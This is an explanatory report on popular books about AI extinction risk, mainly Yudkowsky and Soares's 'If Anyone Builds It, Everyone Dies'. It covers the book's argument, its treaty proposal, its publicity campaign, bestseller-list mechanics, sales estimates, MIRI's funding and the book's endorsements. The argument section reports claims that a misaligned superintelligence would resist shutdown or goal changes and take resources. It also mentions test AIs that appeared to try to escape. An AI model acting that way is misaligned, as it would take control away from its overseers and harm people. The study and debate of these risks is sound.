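# Popular books on AI extinction risk: how they are read, reviewed and adopted by institutions

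## Which books argue that AI could end humanity, and what do they claim?

Since 2013, several books for general readers have argued that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently take away people's control over their own future. The best known is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (*If Anyone Builds It*), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. Its main predecessor is Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014).

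A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Extinction risk from AI is the chance that advanced AI kills all humans. Existential risk also includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of the future. Writers often blur these two risks. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that both worriers and critics use the terms loosely. So when two authors give different percentages, they may be estimating different things.

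### The books

- *Our Final Invention* (2013), by the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, came from a trade press. Barrat warns that developers are racing toward machines they will be unable to control. He returned to the subject in *The Intelligence Explosion* (2025), two weeks before *If Anyone Builds It* appeared.
- *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, came from a university press, Oxford. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would be very hard to control and might take over the world to achieve its goals.
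- *Life 3.0* (2017), by the physicist Max Tegmark, is a trade book that lays out possible futures with AI, from utopias to dystopias.
- *Human Compatible* (2019), by Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, came from Penguin, a large trade house. Russell thinks researchers can avert the worst by rebuilding AI on different foundations.
- *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, is a trade book about existential risks of every kind. Ord rates AI as the largest of them.
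- *The Coming Wave* (2023), by the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman with Michael Bhaskar, is a trade book about AI and synthetic biology. Suleyman fears that states will fail to contain either, and extinction is only one of the harms he considers.
- *Uncontrollable* (2023), by Darren McKee, is an independently published primer on superintelligence for readers with no technical background.
- *If Anyone Builds It* (2025) came from Little, Brown, a large trade house. The title is the thesis.
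- *Obsolete* (2026), by Garrison Lovely, a journalist, came from OR Books and Nation Books, two small presses of the political left. Lovely treats the threat to human survival together with the industry's drive to replace workers, and wants to stop the race.
- *The AGI Chronicles* (2026), by the technology journalist Kevin Roose, is an inside history of the race to superintelligence, according to CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI*. It belongs here for its subject more than for a thesis of its own.

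Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has also written a book with Barss, *Smarter Than Us* (2027). Viking, a Penguin imprint, plans to release it on January 26, 2027.

### Who wrote *If Anyone Builds It*

Yudkowsky and Soares both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. By MIRI's account, Yudkowsky founded it under another name in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, the opposite of its current aim. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had concluded that such an AI would not share human values by default, and the institute turned to alignment. He also wrote the essays that gave rise to LessWrong, a community blog on reasoning and AI. Soares, a former Microsoft and Google employee, is MIRI's president.

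By 2020 the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had grown pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and in 2023 they began to put much of their effort into persuading the public and politicians. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) is part of that campaign. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) called the book the main recent focus of its communications team. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they hope to rally enough decision-makers and ordinary people to get the danger taken seriously, so it is fair to judge the book by its effects as well as by whether it is right.

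### The argument in four steps

Stripped down, the case goes like this:

1. Companies grow AI systems; they do not design them.
2. Training does not fix the goals those systems end up with.
3. A system much smarter than people would win a conflict with them.
4. So development toward superintelligence has to stop everywhere.

In the podcast interview *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), Soares explained what "grown" means. When the chess program Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, engineers had written its code and knew what each part did. Today's developers gather enormous amounts of data and computing power, then run a process that adjusts the numbers inside a model in response to each piece of data. They understand this process but not the numbers it produces. Soares likens them to animal breeders who know all about the pens and very little about the DNA.

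If nobody writes an AI's goals in, training has to instil them, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it won't do so reliably. MIRI's *The Problem*, a long online statement of the same case, compares this to evolution. Natural selection shaped humans only to pass on their genes, but it gave them cravings that used to go along with doing so, such as a taste for sugar and fat. That taste served people well until they could manufacture junk food. Similarly, a model trained to be helpful may come to pursue something that merely accompanied helpfulness during training, and the difference may not show until the model is powerful enough to get that thing by other means. Passing an ethics test shows little about a model's values, because the model can give the answers its examiners want without sharing their values.

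Laboratory tests have produced some evidence of unintended goals in AIs, and Soares interprets it cautiously. He told Bateman that AIs in tests have appeared to try to escape, but that they may have been playing a role.

The argument is that a capable AI system with an alien goal would compete with people for land, energy and materials, even without malice, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. Soares compares this to builders who don't hate ants but destroy their home when they put up a skyscraper. MIRI adds that such a system would treat attempts to switch it off or change its goal as obstacles.

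Soares expects an AI to win a conflict with humans because he pictures it having the kind of intelligence that separates humans from mice and thinking far faster than people do. Predicting how to fight it, he argued, would be like people in 1800 predicting how to fight a modern army. His interviewer, Jon Bateman, raised the good objection that early humans had no smarter species watching them, ready to switch them off, whereas a new AI would. Soares granted that this improves the odds, though not by much. He argued that developers can learn from failures in weak systems, but at some point an alignment method has to work on a system that could escape, and then a failure may be final. This reply matters because someone who expects the lessons from weaker systems to carry over can accept most of the earlier steps in the argument and still reject the near-certainty of the book's title.

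In the interview, Soares said that superintelligence might arrive that same year or take ten years, and would probably take less than twenty.

The demand to stop needs more support than the first three steps supply. They yield a conditional: if someone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone dies. To get from there to a worldwide halt, a reader must also believe that better techniques won't arrive in time and that governments could enforce a ban. The book's website offers *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* to show what a ban might look like. Under the draft:

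- States would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic by which engineers measure training. The largest models of 2023 had already passed that mark.
- States would report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, including runs by companies under their jurisdiction, in advance to a new international agency, which could refuse or pause it.
- Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to sit in a declared site under the agency's monitoring.
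- The agency could grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

Soares told Bateman that people could keep ChatGPT. He said enforcement should rely on diplomacy and monitoring before sabotage, such as Stuxnet, the computer virus that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's nuclear program. Force would be a last resort, but he wants states to say plainly that they would use it.

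In a separate proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's governance team calls for postponing superintelligence, possibly for decades. The team opens by asking what governments should do if the chance of extinction were "only" 10%, which suggests it wants the support of people who don't share the book's confidence.

### How the other authors differ

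Many people argue that AI could end humanity, but their estimates of the risk differ. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at about one in ten, which includes outcomes short of extinction. Hinton has at different times given 10% over twenty years and more than 50%. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that human-level AI might be years or centuries away, and his claim was mostly about what would happen once it arrived.

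Russell also disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about what goes wrong. His favorite illustration is King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and then couldn't eat because his food turned to gold. His remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and keep learning it from them. MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, considers the Midas problem real but premature to worry about, because developers can't yet reliably give a system any goal they choose, even a bad one. Readers persuaded by Russell will want better research, while those persuaded by Yudkowsky and Soares will doubt that research can finish in time.

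Bostrom also wanted researchers to solve the control problem before anyone needed the solution. Suleyman favors containment through technical and political measures. Hinton, though alarmed, disagrees most with Yudkowsky and Soares about the remedy. According to the publisher's description of *Smarter Than Us*, he believes that nobody can or should stop AI's advance, and he asks whether people could make the machines care about them.

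Soares thinks the gap is narrower than it looks. He told Bateman that many of his colleagues regard a halt as impossible rather than undesirable. He compares their odds to those of a bridge with a 25% chance of collapse, which any city would close. The comparison assumes that a halt is possible, which is where he and those colleagues disagree.

### The books that reject the thesis

Other authors reject the argument that AI could end humanity. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "AI" is a marketing label for various kinds of automation, and that predictions of doom add to the hype just as predictions of paradise do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are milder in *AI Snake Oil* (2024). They accept that some AI works well, and think society should defend itself against particular misuses instead of planning around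 a rogue superintelligence. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker attacks Silicon Valley's futurism more broadly.

Such critics often complain that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed this "Distraction Argument" premise by premise and found its causal claims weak. For instance, they saw no evidence that talk of existential risk had driven investment in AI; ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. The team is not neutral, since one member works at the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded and which campaigns on AI risk. But even if the critics are right about the effects of the debate, that doesn't settle whether a superintelligence would kill anyone.

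### Five levels of influence

People who say that one of these books "had an impact" can mean very different things. It helps to separate five.

- Attention: people buy, review or discuss the book. *If Anyone Builds It* made the New York Times bestseller list.
- Endorsement: someone recommends it in public. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's AI center, supplied a blurb, a short endorsement that goes on a book or its website, for Yudkowsky and Soares.
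- Assigned reading: an employer, course or official body requires the book or formally recommends it. A borderline case is GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, in which the charity evaluator points its readers to *Superintelligence*.
- Stated influence: a decision-maker reports that the book affected their thinking. A minister who told an interviewer that *The Precipice* had changed her mind would be an example.
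- Changed practice: a rule, budget, hire, product decision or law would have been different without the book. A government that capped training runs because its leaders had read *If Anyone Builds It* would qualify.

Evidence for one level is often weak evidence for the next. Many people who buy a book about AI doom were already worried, so sales can't show that it persuaded anyone. Shanahan wrote in his blurb that he is skeptical that the current path leads to extinction, but he recommends a serious look at the proposals. GiveWell likewise declines to endorse all of Bostrom's arguments. A teacher can assign a book to criticize it. People who credit a book with changing their minds may overestimate its influence, or may still act as they would have without it.

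Checking dates can prevent some mistakes about whether a book influenced a law. New York enacted the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, in December 2025, months before Lovely's *Obsolete* came out. Alex Bores, the legislator who wrote the act, called the book a masterpiece, but his praise isn't evidence that the book led to the law.

Changed practice is the hardest level to establish because AI was changing at the same time. In its own history, MIRI credits the success of ChatGPT, not any book, with starting a much wider discussion of extinction risk in 2023. A company or government that became more cautious after that year may have been reacting to the technology itself. The levels also don't have to come in order, since an official who has never opened the book can act on a briefing from an aide who read it.

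## How does such a book reach its readers?

Yudkowsky had been making his case about AI online, for free, for about twenty years before he and Soares put it in a book. The book was for people who would never go looking for the argument, and this explains most of what MIRI did in 2025. MIRI chose a commercial publisher and a blunt title, pushed for preorders to get the book onto the bestseller lists, and then sent the authors out to a very wide range of interviewers.

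### The publisher and the title

In May 2025, four months before release, Soares told LessWrong readers in *Eliezer and I wrote a book* that the book was about 60,000 words long and written for a broad audience. He warned the site's regulars to expect better wording rather than surprises.

One commenter, who had heard about the book from a terrified friend, asked why anyone should have to wait four months to read it if the danger was so close. A MIRI employee replied that publishers don't move any faster, and that a more typical schedule would have added another 3 to 20 months. MIRI could have self-published sooner but expected to reach a much smaller audience that way. The employee conceded that the wait was a real drawback, but thought that a top publishing house and a conventional media tour justified it.

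The blunt title of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* fits Soares's hopes for the book. He thought many people were alarmed about AI but worried about sounding alarmist, and he hoped the book would get them talking about the danger. The American edition is subtitled *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. The British edition has the same title but a calmer subtitle, *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*.

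The cover got a poor reception on LessWrong, where several commenters thought it looked cheap. One had at first mistaken the book for a self-published one, although the reason for waiting was to have a real publisher. A defender replied that Bill Gates's *How to Avoid a Climate Disaster* also had a text-only cover. Another commenter suggested that the design should appeal to people who buy books in airports, not to LessWrong users, and that a focus group could settle the matter.

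### Preorders

Soares asked for preorders above all because they count toward a book's first-week sales, which determine its place on the bestseller list. Early preorders also affect how many copies the publisher prints, which affects how much stock shops hold and therefore how prominently they display the book. So an order placed before the first printing in mid-June helped the campaign more than one placed in September. The publisher had told the authors that 10,000 preorders would give them a good chance of making the list, depending on the competition, and that 20,000 would be a big deal.

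MIRI encouraged early orders by inviting those buyers to two online events. In August, Soares talked with Tim Urban, who writes the popular blog *Wait But Why*, and in September both authors, Yudkowsky and Soares, took questions. MIRI also ran a competition to design advertisements. People could win free copies in a giveaway on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books, and the book was listed on NetGalley, where reviewers and librarians request advance copies.

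Another MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave more detailed advice. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI.) The employee said that American preorders counted most, and that an order of more than about 50 copies might hurt the book's ranking but ten or so should be fine. The employee also asked people to buy only copies that someone would read.

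Some supporters treated a preorder as a kind of donation. One LessWrong commenter called it a very cheap way to improve the odds for the future. Most appeals to preorder went to people who already knew the argument, but the early orders may have helped the book reach others later by getting it into shops.

Other authors have used the same community in similar ways. To promote *Obsolete*, Lovely posted *Help me launch Obsolete* on the Effective Altruism Forum. People who preordered from the publisher would get 15% off and receive the book in May 2026, weeks before its wide release on June 23. In *Giving away copies of Uncontrollable by Darren McKee*, a supporter offered to buy the book for anyone who asked, and later arranged for a service called Impact Books to send out the copies. The supporter especially wanted to reach people new to AI risk. Few of them read the forum where the offer appeared,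 so reaching them depended on passing copies on to friends and family.

### How the New York Times list works

*If Anyone Builds It* went on sale in the United States on Tuesday, September 16, 2025, and in Britain two days later. MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025) told supporters that this week mattered a lot and suggested buying a few copies as Christmas gifts. The sales week ended on Saturday, so the book's first-week sales covered five days in the shops plus four months of preorders.

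*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached 7th place on the New York Times bestseller list for combined print and e-book nonfiction and 8th on the list for hardcover nonfiction, according to the LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*.

Such a rank is hard to interpret. The Times says it surveys tens of thousands of bookstores every week, but it keeps their identities secret. Authors speculate about how it weights the data, according to a report carried by Interlochen Public Radio (2026). Publishers don't know the formula either, so the reporter on a Michigan Public (2019) story about the list had to ask them for educated guesses.

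People try to game the list, and the secrecy makes that harder. The crudest method is to buy a book in bulk. The Times's editors decide case by case whether to count bulk purchases. Matesic explains in *How Does the New York Times Bestseller List Work?* that they mark a title with a dagger when they have included such sales. Donald Trump Jr.'s *Triggered* carried one in 2019. A campaign that asks thousands of supporters to buy one to ten copies each is different, since those are real purchases by real people. But because of such campaigns, a high first-week rank can reflect a well-organized following as much as wide public interest.

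Authors care about the list because it also creates sales. Laura McGrath, who teaches the history of bestsellers at Temple University, told the radio reporter that a place on the list has a "snowball effect", in which shops and readers notice the listed books, which then sell more. Soares reasoned the same way and wanted his existing supporters to buy early so that strangers would see the book later.

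### How many copies?

The list gives ranks but not sales figures, so the sales needed for a given rank have to be estimated. According to a forum post from shortly before the release, which cited a question session about the book, it had about 5,000 preorders and another 20,000 would put it in first place. This implies that first place takes about 25,000 copies.

Sales from two weeks before the book's release week suggest that this is about right for a normal week. *Sister Wife*, a memoir by the reality-television star Christine Brown Woolley, ranked first in *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2025) for the week ending September 6. In its opening week it ranked only fourth in *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2025), a list from the trade magazine Publishers Weekly that, unlike the Times list, gives unit sales. The third-place book had sold 28,436 copies, so *Sister Wife* topped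 the Times list with fewer sales than that.

The two rankings also show that the Times doesn't rank books only by copies sold within one broad category. *The Avatar*, by the religious author Jonathan Cahn, ranked first in Publishers Weekly with 30,871 copies but wasn't in the Times's top three. The Times may have put it in another category or given its sales less weight.

The sales needed also vary a great deal from week to week. *New Trump book, 'Regime Change,' has sold 300,000 copies* (Barrow, 2026) reported that *Regime Change*, a book about Donald Trump's presidency by Maggie Haberman and Jonathan Swan, sold more than 300,000 copies in its opening week in June 2026. The publisher's figure includes e-books, audiobooks and unfilled orders, so it isn't strictly comparable, but 25,000 copies would still have fallen far short that week.

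A rough estimate of first-week sales for *If Anyone Builds It* is 5,000 to 25,000 copies, counting print and e-books together. The lower figure assumes that the report of 5,000 preorders was right and that few people canceled. The upper figure is reasonable because the book didn't come first that week, but it isn't a strict limit, since nobody outside the trade knows how many copies the top book sold. The forum post also quoted a chatbot's guess of 8,000 to 15,000, which adds little because the chatbot had no sales data for the book.

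*If Anyone Builds It* did not make the hardcover nonfiction top ten in Publishers Weekly (2025) for the week ending September 20, which was based on print sales from the data service BookScan. At least ten hardcovers in this broader category therefore sold more copies through the outlets that BookScan covers. This is consistent with the book's 8th place in the Times, because five of the ten were cookbooks, diet books or self-help, which the Times normally ranks on a separate list.

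A book's weekly sales rank doesn't show its total sales. In an early-September ranking, *The Avatar* sold 30,871 copies in its first week, and Mel Robbins's self-help book *The Let Them Theory* sold 29,653. But Robbins's book was in its 37th week on the list and had already sold 2.1 million copies that year, while *The Avatar* had only its first-week sales. A single week's rank also doesn't show whether a book will keep selling. Books with large preorder campaigns have an added reason to drop in later weeks, because months of orders are counted in the first.

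No reliable public sales total seems to exist for *If Anyone Builds It*, *Superintelligence* or *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill's 2022 book about protecting future generations. Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people would have known MacAskill, asked how many copies of his book had sold and, failing that, how to estimate the number. The chatbot's guesses for lifetime sales of *If Anyone Builds It* were 20,000 to 30,000 with modest success, 40,000 to 60,000 if the publicity lasted, and more than 100,000 if the book became part of a big public debate. These guesses are useful mainly as a reminder that a nonfiction bestseller can reach far fewer than one American in a thousand.

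A commenter on the LessWrong post about the list noticed that the book had few Amazon reviews and asked what its rank meant if reviews are a fair guide to sales. The best answer is that the book sold well that week, and that more shops would probably stock it as a result.

### Interviews and excerpts

Many more people heard Yudkowsky or Soares talk about the book than bought it. Soares had already appeared on Fox News by July 2025, and by release day he had been on *War Room*, the podcast of Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The New York Times ran a profile of Yudkowsky by Kevin Roose, who also interviewed him on the podcast *Hard Fork*. *The Atlantic* published a long edited excerpt from the second chapter, so its readers could read part of the argument without buying the book.

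MIRI (2025) reported that by December the authors had also given interviews to CNN, ABC, NPR, CBS, the liberal columnist Ezra Klein, the science educator Hank Green and the writer Sam Harris. This political spread is unusual for a book that asks governments to shut down an industry. It also suited MIRI, which felt that people are more receptive when they hear about the problem from someone they already trust.

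In its fundraising appeal, MIRI wrote that "millions" had viewed interviews and appearances by the two authors. This is the only audience figure MIRI gave, and it is imprecise because video sites count views rather than people. Someone who watched three of the interviews is counted three times, and someone who left after a minute may count the same as someone who stayed for two hours.

Even so, viewers probably far outnumber buyers. If "millions" means only two million views, and the book eventually sells 100,000 copies, the chatbot's figure for a breakout success, there would be twenty views for every copy sold. At 25,000 copies there would be eighty. Neither the view count nor the sales figure is firm, but they would have to be very different to reverse the conclusion.

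Readers get the whole case in the order the authors chose, while people who watch an interview get whatever the interviewer asks about. Readers can also look up objections in a long online supplement, which let the authors keep the book short. One advance reader praised the book for telling a unified story without getting bogged down in replies. Viewers may hear a better objection than they would have thought of themselves if the interviewer is skeptical, as Jon Bateman was, but they may hear only the conclusion if the interviewer is friendly.

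### Videos and reading groups

Other people then retold the book. The most elaborate retelling came from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that runs a YouTube channel called *AI in Context*. Its presenter, Aric, interviewed Soares for five hours, and the team built a video around the story in the middle of the book, in which Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI company making a fateful decision about a system called Sable. The video also includes interviews with a sitting congressman, a former senior AI adviser to Trump and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who react very differently to the book's claims.

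80,000 Hours changed the Sable story in several respects for its video and published an explanation of the changes. Its companion page, *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, also links to critics of the book, including MacAskill. Someone who watched the video and followed the links might get a more balanced picture than someone who read only the book. But they would also have met a somewhat different argument, so anyone who wants to know whether the book changed minds has to decide whether to count people persuaded by the video.

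The video also serves as recruitment, because the same page offers a free book to people who sign up for the newsletter and points them toward courses and jobs in AI safety. Before the release, a forum post had urged AI safety groups to prepare web pages for readers who wanted to do something. One reply pointed out that MIRI thinks a considerable share of AI safety work is useless or worse, so people who agree with the book may not belong in the usual courses and jobs. Another commenter feared that success would draw hostile press coverage to LessWrong, a community with many odd habits that reporters could mock.

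Reading groups were a smaller route. MIRI published discussion questions, offered to help find facilitators and said it might supply copies. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, scheduled readings of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares in Britain, Germany, the United States and Australia in September and October 2025. It wanted attendees to start speaking up for a treaty, so these events probably drew mostly people who were already sympathetic. The book also got beyond campaigners, since a local nonfiction book club chose it, according to the Meetup event listing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares*. The number of such clubs is unknown.

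### The first year

The campaign continued into 2026 in new formats and languages. Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian editions were out by the spring, with Dutch, Brazilian Portuguese and Japanese ones due in March and April, according to 4o4 AI's *MIRI Newsletter 125*, a summary of the institute's news. Yudkowsky also appears in a documentary, screened at Sundance and SXSW, in which the director Daniel Roher investigates AI risk while preparing for the birth of a child. MIRI had no part in making the film, so the book's campaign didn't have to find or pay for its audience.

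It is less clear whether the subject was holding the public's attention. In December 2025, MIRI reported that mainstream coverage of the AI industry now routinely mentioned the possibility of a rogue superintelligence, and that the strangers and friends its staff talked to were much more aware of the issue. A few months later, Soares was a guest on a podcast with the opposite premise, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* According to the episode's introduction, people had moved on from the open letters and warnings of a few years before to using AI for work, school and children's parties. Both accounts are impressions, and MIRI more or less admitted this about its own, since it hoped to hire someone in 2026 to measure which kinds of communication work.

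On September 16, 2026, the anniversary of the release, Yudkowsky and Soares gave away 1,000 Amazon e-books of *If Anyone Builds It* and invited people to send one to a friend or relative. The British paperback was due the next day at £12.99. A thousand copies is small compared with even the low estimate of first-week sales, and a free e-book is easy to claim and never open. But gifts have an advantage over preorders because they may reach people who weren't looking for the book.

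It helps to distinguish between people who bought the book, people who read it, and people who met its argument only through an interview, a video or an article. Buyers are the easiest to estimate, and in the first week they probably numbered in the thousands or low tens of thousands. Nobody has counted readers. Some buyers never finish a book, or never start it, while others lend their copy or bought it for someone else, so there could be fewer or more readers than buyers. The third group is almost certainly the largest, and much less is known about what they took from the argument.

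### What it cost

The campaign lost money, as MIRI had expected. Before the release, the authors said they wouldn't "ever see a dime" unless the book did dramatically better than they expected. MIRI later reported that the cost of producing and promoting it had "far exceeded any income", but didn't give a figure for the book alone. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million on all its work in 2025, which is within its usual range, so the campaign seems to have shifted its spending rather than greatly increased it.

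By a rough estimate, a book like this could hardly pay for itself through royalties. At $3 a copy, a plausible hardcover royalty, 100,000 sales would bring in $300,000. MIRI's communications team had about seven full-time employees, including the two authors, and its projected outreach budget for 2026 was $3.2 million. A publisher can make money from such a book because it doesn't pay for most of the staff and outreach.

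In December 2025 MIRI had enough money for 15 months and wanted enough for 24, so it ran its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. The target included $1.6 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, had promised in matching funds. MIRI reported in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) that donors had given $1.8 million. The matching funds brought the total to $3.4 million, a little over half the target but still the best result of any fundraiser in MIRI's history. More than two-thirds of the donations arrived on or after Christmas Day.

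The donations are a poor measure of the book's effect. About 350 people gave, and 195 of them were new donors, who supplied 38% of the money. These new donors gave roughly $3,500 each on average, so the money does not appear to have come from thousands of readers making small gifts. MIRI also hadn't held a fundraiser since 2019, so a new donor could easily be someone who had followed its work for years.

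In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete MIRI's fundraiser, and shortly after that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Together, the two donors gave about seven times as much as everyone who had answered the public appeal. MIRI didn't say that the book had prompted either gift.

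## Who endorses these books, and what does an endorsement commit them to?

Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, endorsed *If Anyone Builds It*, as did the actor Mark Ruffalo, Steve Bannon and a retired general. MIRI took the response as a sign that more public figures worry about superintelligence than had said so. That may well be true, but many of the endorsers didn't say whether they think the book is right, and at least one said he doubts that it is.

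### How authors get blurbs

An author normally sends the manuscript to other writers, mostly better-known ones, and hopes for a line that the publisher can print on the jacket, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Are Gripping, Brilliant Book Blurbs on Their Way Out* explains. British publishers ask authors early on "who they know", according to The Bookseller's *To blurb or not to blurb* (2025), so well-connected authors start with an advantage. In *Why Simon & Schuster's Flagship Imprint Won't Require Blurbs Anymore*, Manning, who runs the imprint, complained that this trade in favors often rewards connections over talent. More and more authors have sent him polite excuses, such as being on a "blurb moratorium". Readers see only the favorable answers, so they can't tell how many people the author asked.

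*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) describes who declined to endorse the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. The two emailed famous strangers, such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey, and few replied. Some media personalities said they didn't really do endorsements, though many of them invited the two onto their shows. Most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, although some officials praised the book in private.

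Requests through acquaintances went much better. Bernanke heard about the book from another economist's son, who was a childhood friend of one of Soares's friends. Almost everyone the authors reached through such loose connections thought the issue was important, and most wrote a blurb.

The best figures on endorsement requests are for national security, where Soares thought only seven people had been approached. Five gave strong praise, Shanahan gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time, which Soares suspected was a polite no. No count exists for everyone else. MIRI tried to keep a table of its attempts, but it "quickly devolved into chaos".

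### Who said yes

MIRI's *All Praise for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes 23 people. The publisher's page for the book by Yudkowsky and Soares quotes 33, along with press reviews. Together they quote 34 different people, most of them on both pages.

| Group | Number | Endorsers |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 5 | Yoshua Bengio, Bart Selman, Scott Aaronson, Joan Feigenbaum, Bruce Schneier |
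| Other natural scientists | 2 | Max Tegmark (physics), George Church (genetics) |
| Economists | 1 | Ben Bernanke |
| Historians and philosophers | 3 | Christopher Clark, Dorothy Sue Cobble, Huw Price |
| National security and foreign policy | 7 | Jack Shanahan, Suzanne Spaulding, Jon Wolfsthal, Fiona Hill, R.P. Eddy, Emma Sky, Brooke Taylor |
| Technology industry, present or former | 5 | Emmett Shear, Yishan Wong, Vitalik Buterin, Jaan Tallinn, Daniel Kokotajlo |
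| Entertainers | 7 | Stephen Fry, Mark Ruffalo, Patton Oswalt, Alex Winter, Frances Fisher, Joely Fisher, Grimes |
| Bloggers | 2 | Tim Urban, Scott Alexander |
| Political commentators | 1 | Steve Bannon |
| Other | 1 | Liv Boeree, a poker champion and philanthropist |

Of the computer scientists, only Bengio and Selman specialize in AI. Bengio's endorsement carries the most weight because he won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computing. Nobody on the list holds elected office or works at a leading AI company, which fits Soares's account of who declined.

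At least nine of the 34 endorsers had been publicly worried about AI for some time: Bengio, Selman, Tegmark, Price, Tallinn, Kokotajlo, Aaronson, Urban and Alexander. Tallinn, for instance, co-founded a research center on existential risk. Their support may help sell the book, but it doesn't reveal any previously hidden concern.

The security group's endorsements are more informative because its members had jobs that required them to judge threats, and none was known for warning about superintelligence. Spaulding ran what is now the federal government's main cybersecurity agency, Wolfsthal advised Barack Obama on nuclear security, and Hill and Eddy worked at the White House National Security Council.

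The entertainers can bring the book attention but no expertise, and some had reasons other than extinction to worry about AI. Joely Fisher is an officer of SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, and writes that she has spent years pushing for responsible AI policy. In her blurb, Frances Fisher mentions the threat to jobs and art before the threat to everything else.

Bannon, who is on the right, is the only political commentator on either page. His nearest counterpart on the left is Matthew Yglesias, a center-left writer who recommended the book when it came out. *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, a roundup by the blogger Zvi, includes Yglesias's recommendation. The book has therefore drawn support across party lines, but two commentators are too few to show that the left and right agree about AI.

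### What the blurbs say

Someone who endorses one of these books may mean that its thesis is true, that the risk deserves attention, or only that the book is well written. A person who thinks extinction very unlikely can still honestly praise the prose or call for debate.

Few of the blurbs assert the thesis:

- Wolfsthal wrote that the authors make a compelling case that artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human abilities across the board, would "almost certainly" annihilate humanity.
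- Frances Fisher wrote that the book "doesn't exaggerate".
- Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, was 70% confident that the reader would one day admit that everyone should have listened to Yudkowsky and Soares.
- Tegmark called the competition to build smarter-than-human machines a "suicide race".
- Church wrote that the book shows how to prevent superhuman AI "from killing us all".

Eddy probably belongs with them, since he called AI humanity's "own delete key". That makes about six out of 34. A more generous reader might add Fry, who wrote that we are sleepwalking into disaster.

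Many more endorsers say that the risk deserves attention. Spaulding called the risk an incredibly serious issue but added that readers don't have to agree with the book's prediction or prescriptions. Bernanke recommended the book as a clear and compelling account of the risks that advanced AI "could pose". Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote that the book explains why many people consider superintelligent AI uniquely risky. Shanahan also belongs in this group, despite his skepticism about extinction.

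Schneier, a computer security expert, praised a sober book on "the very real risks of AI" and wrote that both skeptics and believers need to understand its arguments. He seems to be a skeptic himself, since he wrote in 2023 that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction, and compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. His blurb is consistent with that view, but someone who read only the blurb would probably guess that he does think AI poses a risk of extinction.

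A careful blurb can also understate what its writer believes. Bengio called the book a "thought-provoking scenario" and said exploring such possibilities brings out important risks and questions. This is among the most guarded statements on the list, yet Bengio has warned of extinction risk from AI since 2023. Hedged wording therefore doesn't show whether an endorser has doubts.

Other endorsers mainly praise the writing. Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, called the book the best simple explanation of AI risk he had read. Feigenbaum found it quick, clear and useful for anyone following the debate about regulation. Bannon, without giving a reason, called it a landmark book that everyone should read.

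None of the 34 endorsements mentions a treaty, a ban or a halt, although a worldwide halt is the main demand in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Four endorsers, Eddy, Oswalt, Shanahan and Frances Fisher, refer to "guardrails", which could mean anything from safety tests to the monitoring of every large data center. Oswalt even says it is too late to stop AI, the opposite of what Yudkowsky and Soares argue.

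### What the shorter versions leave out

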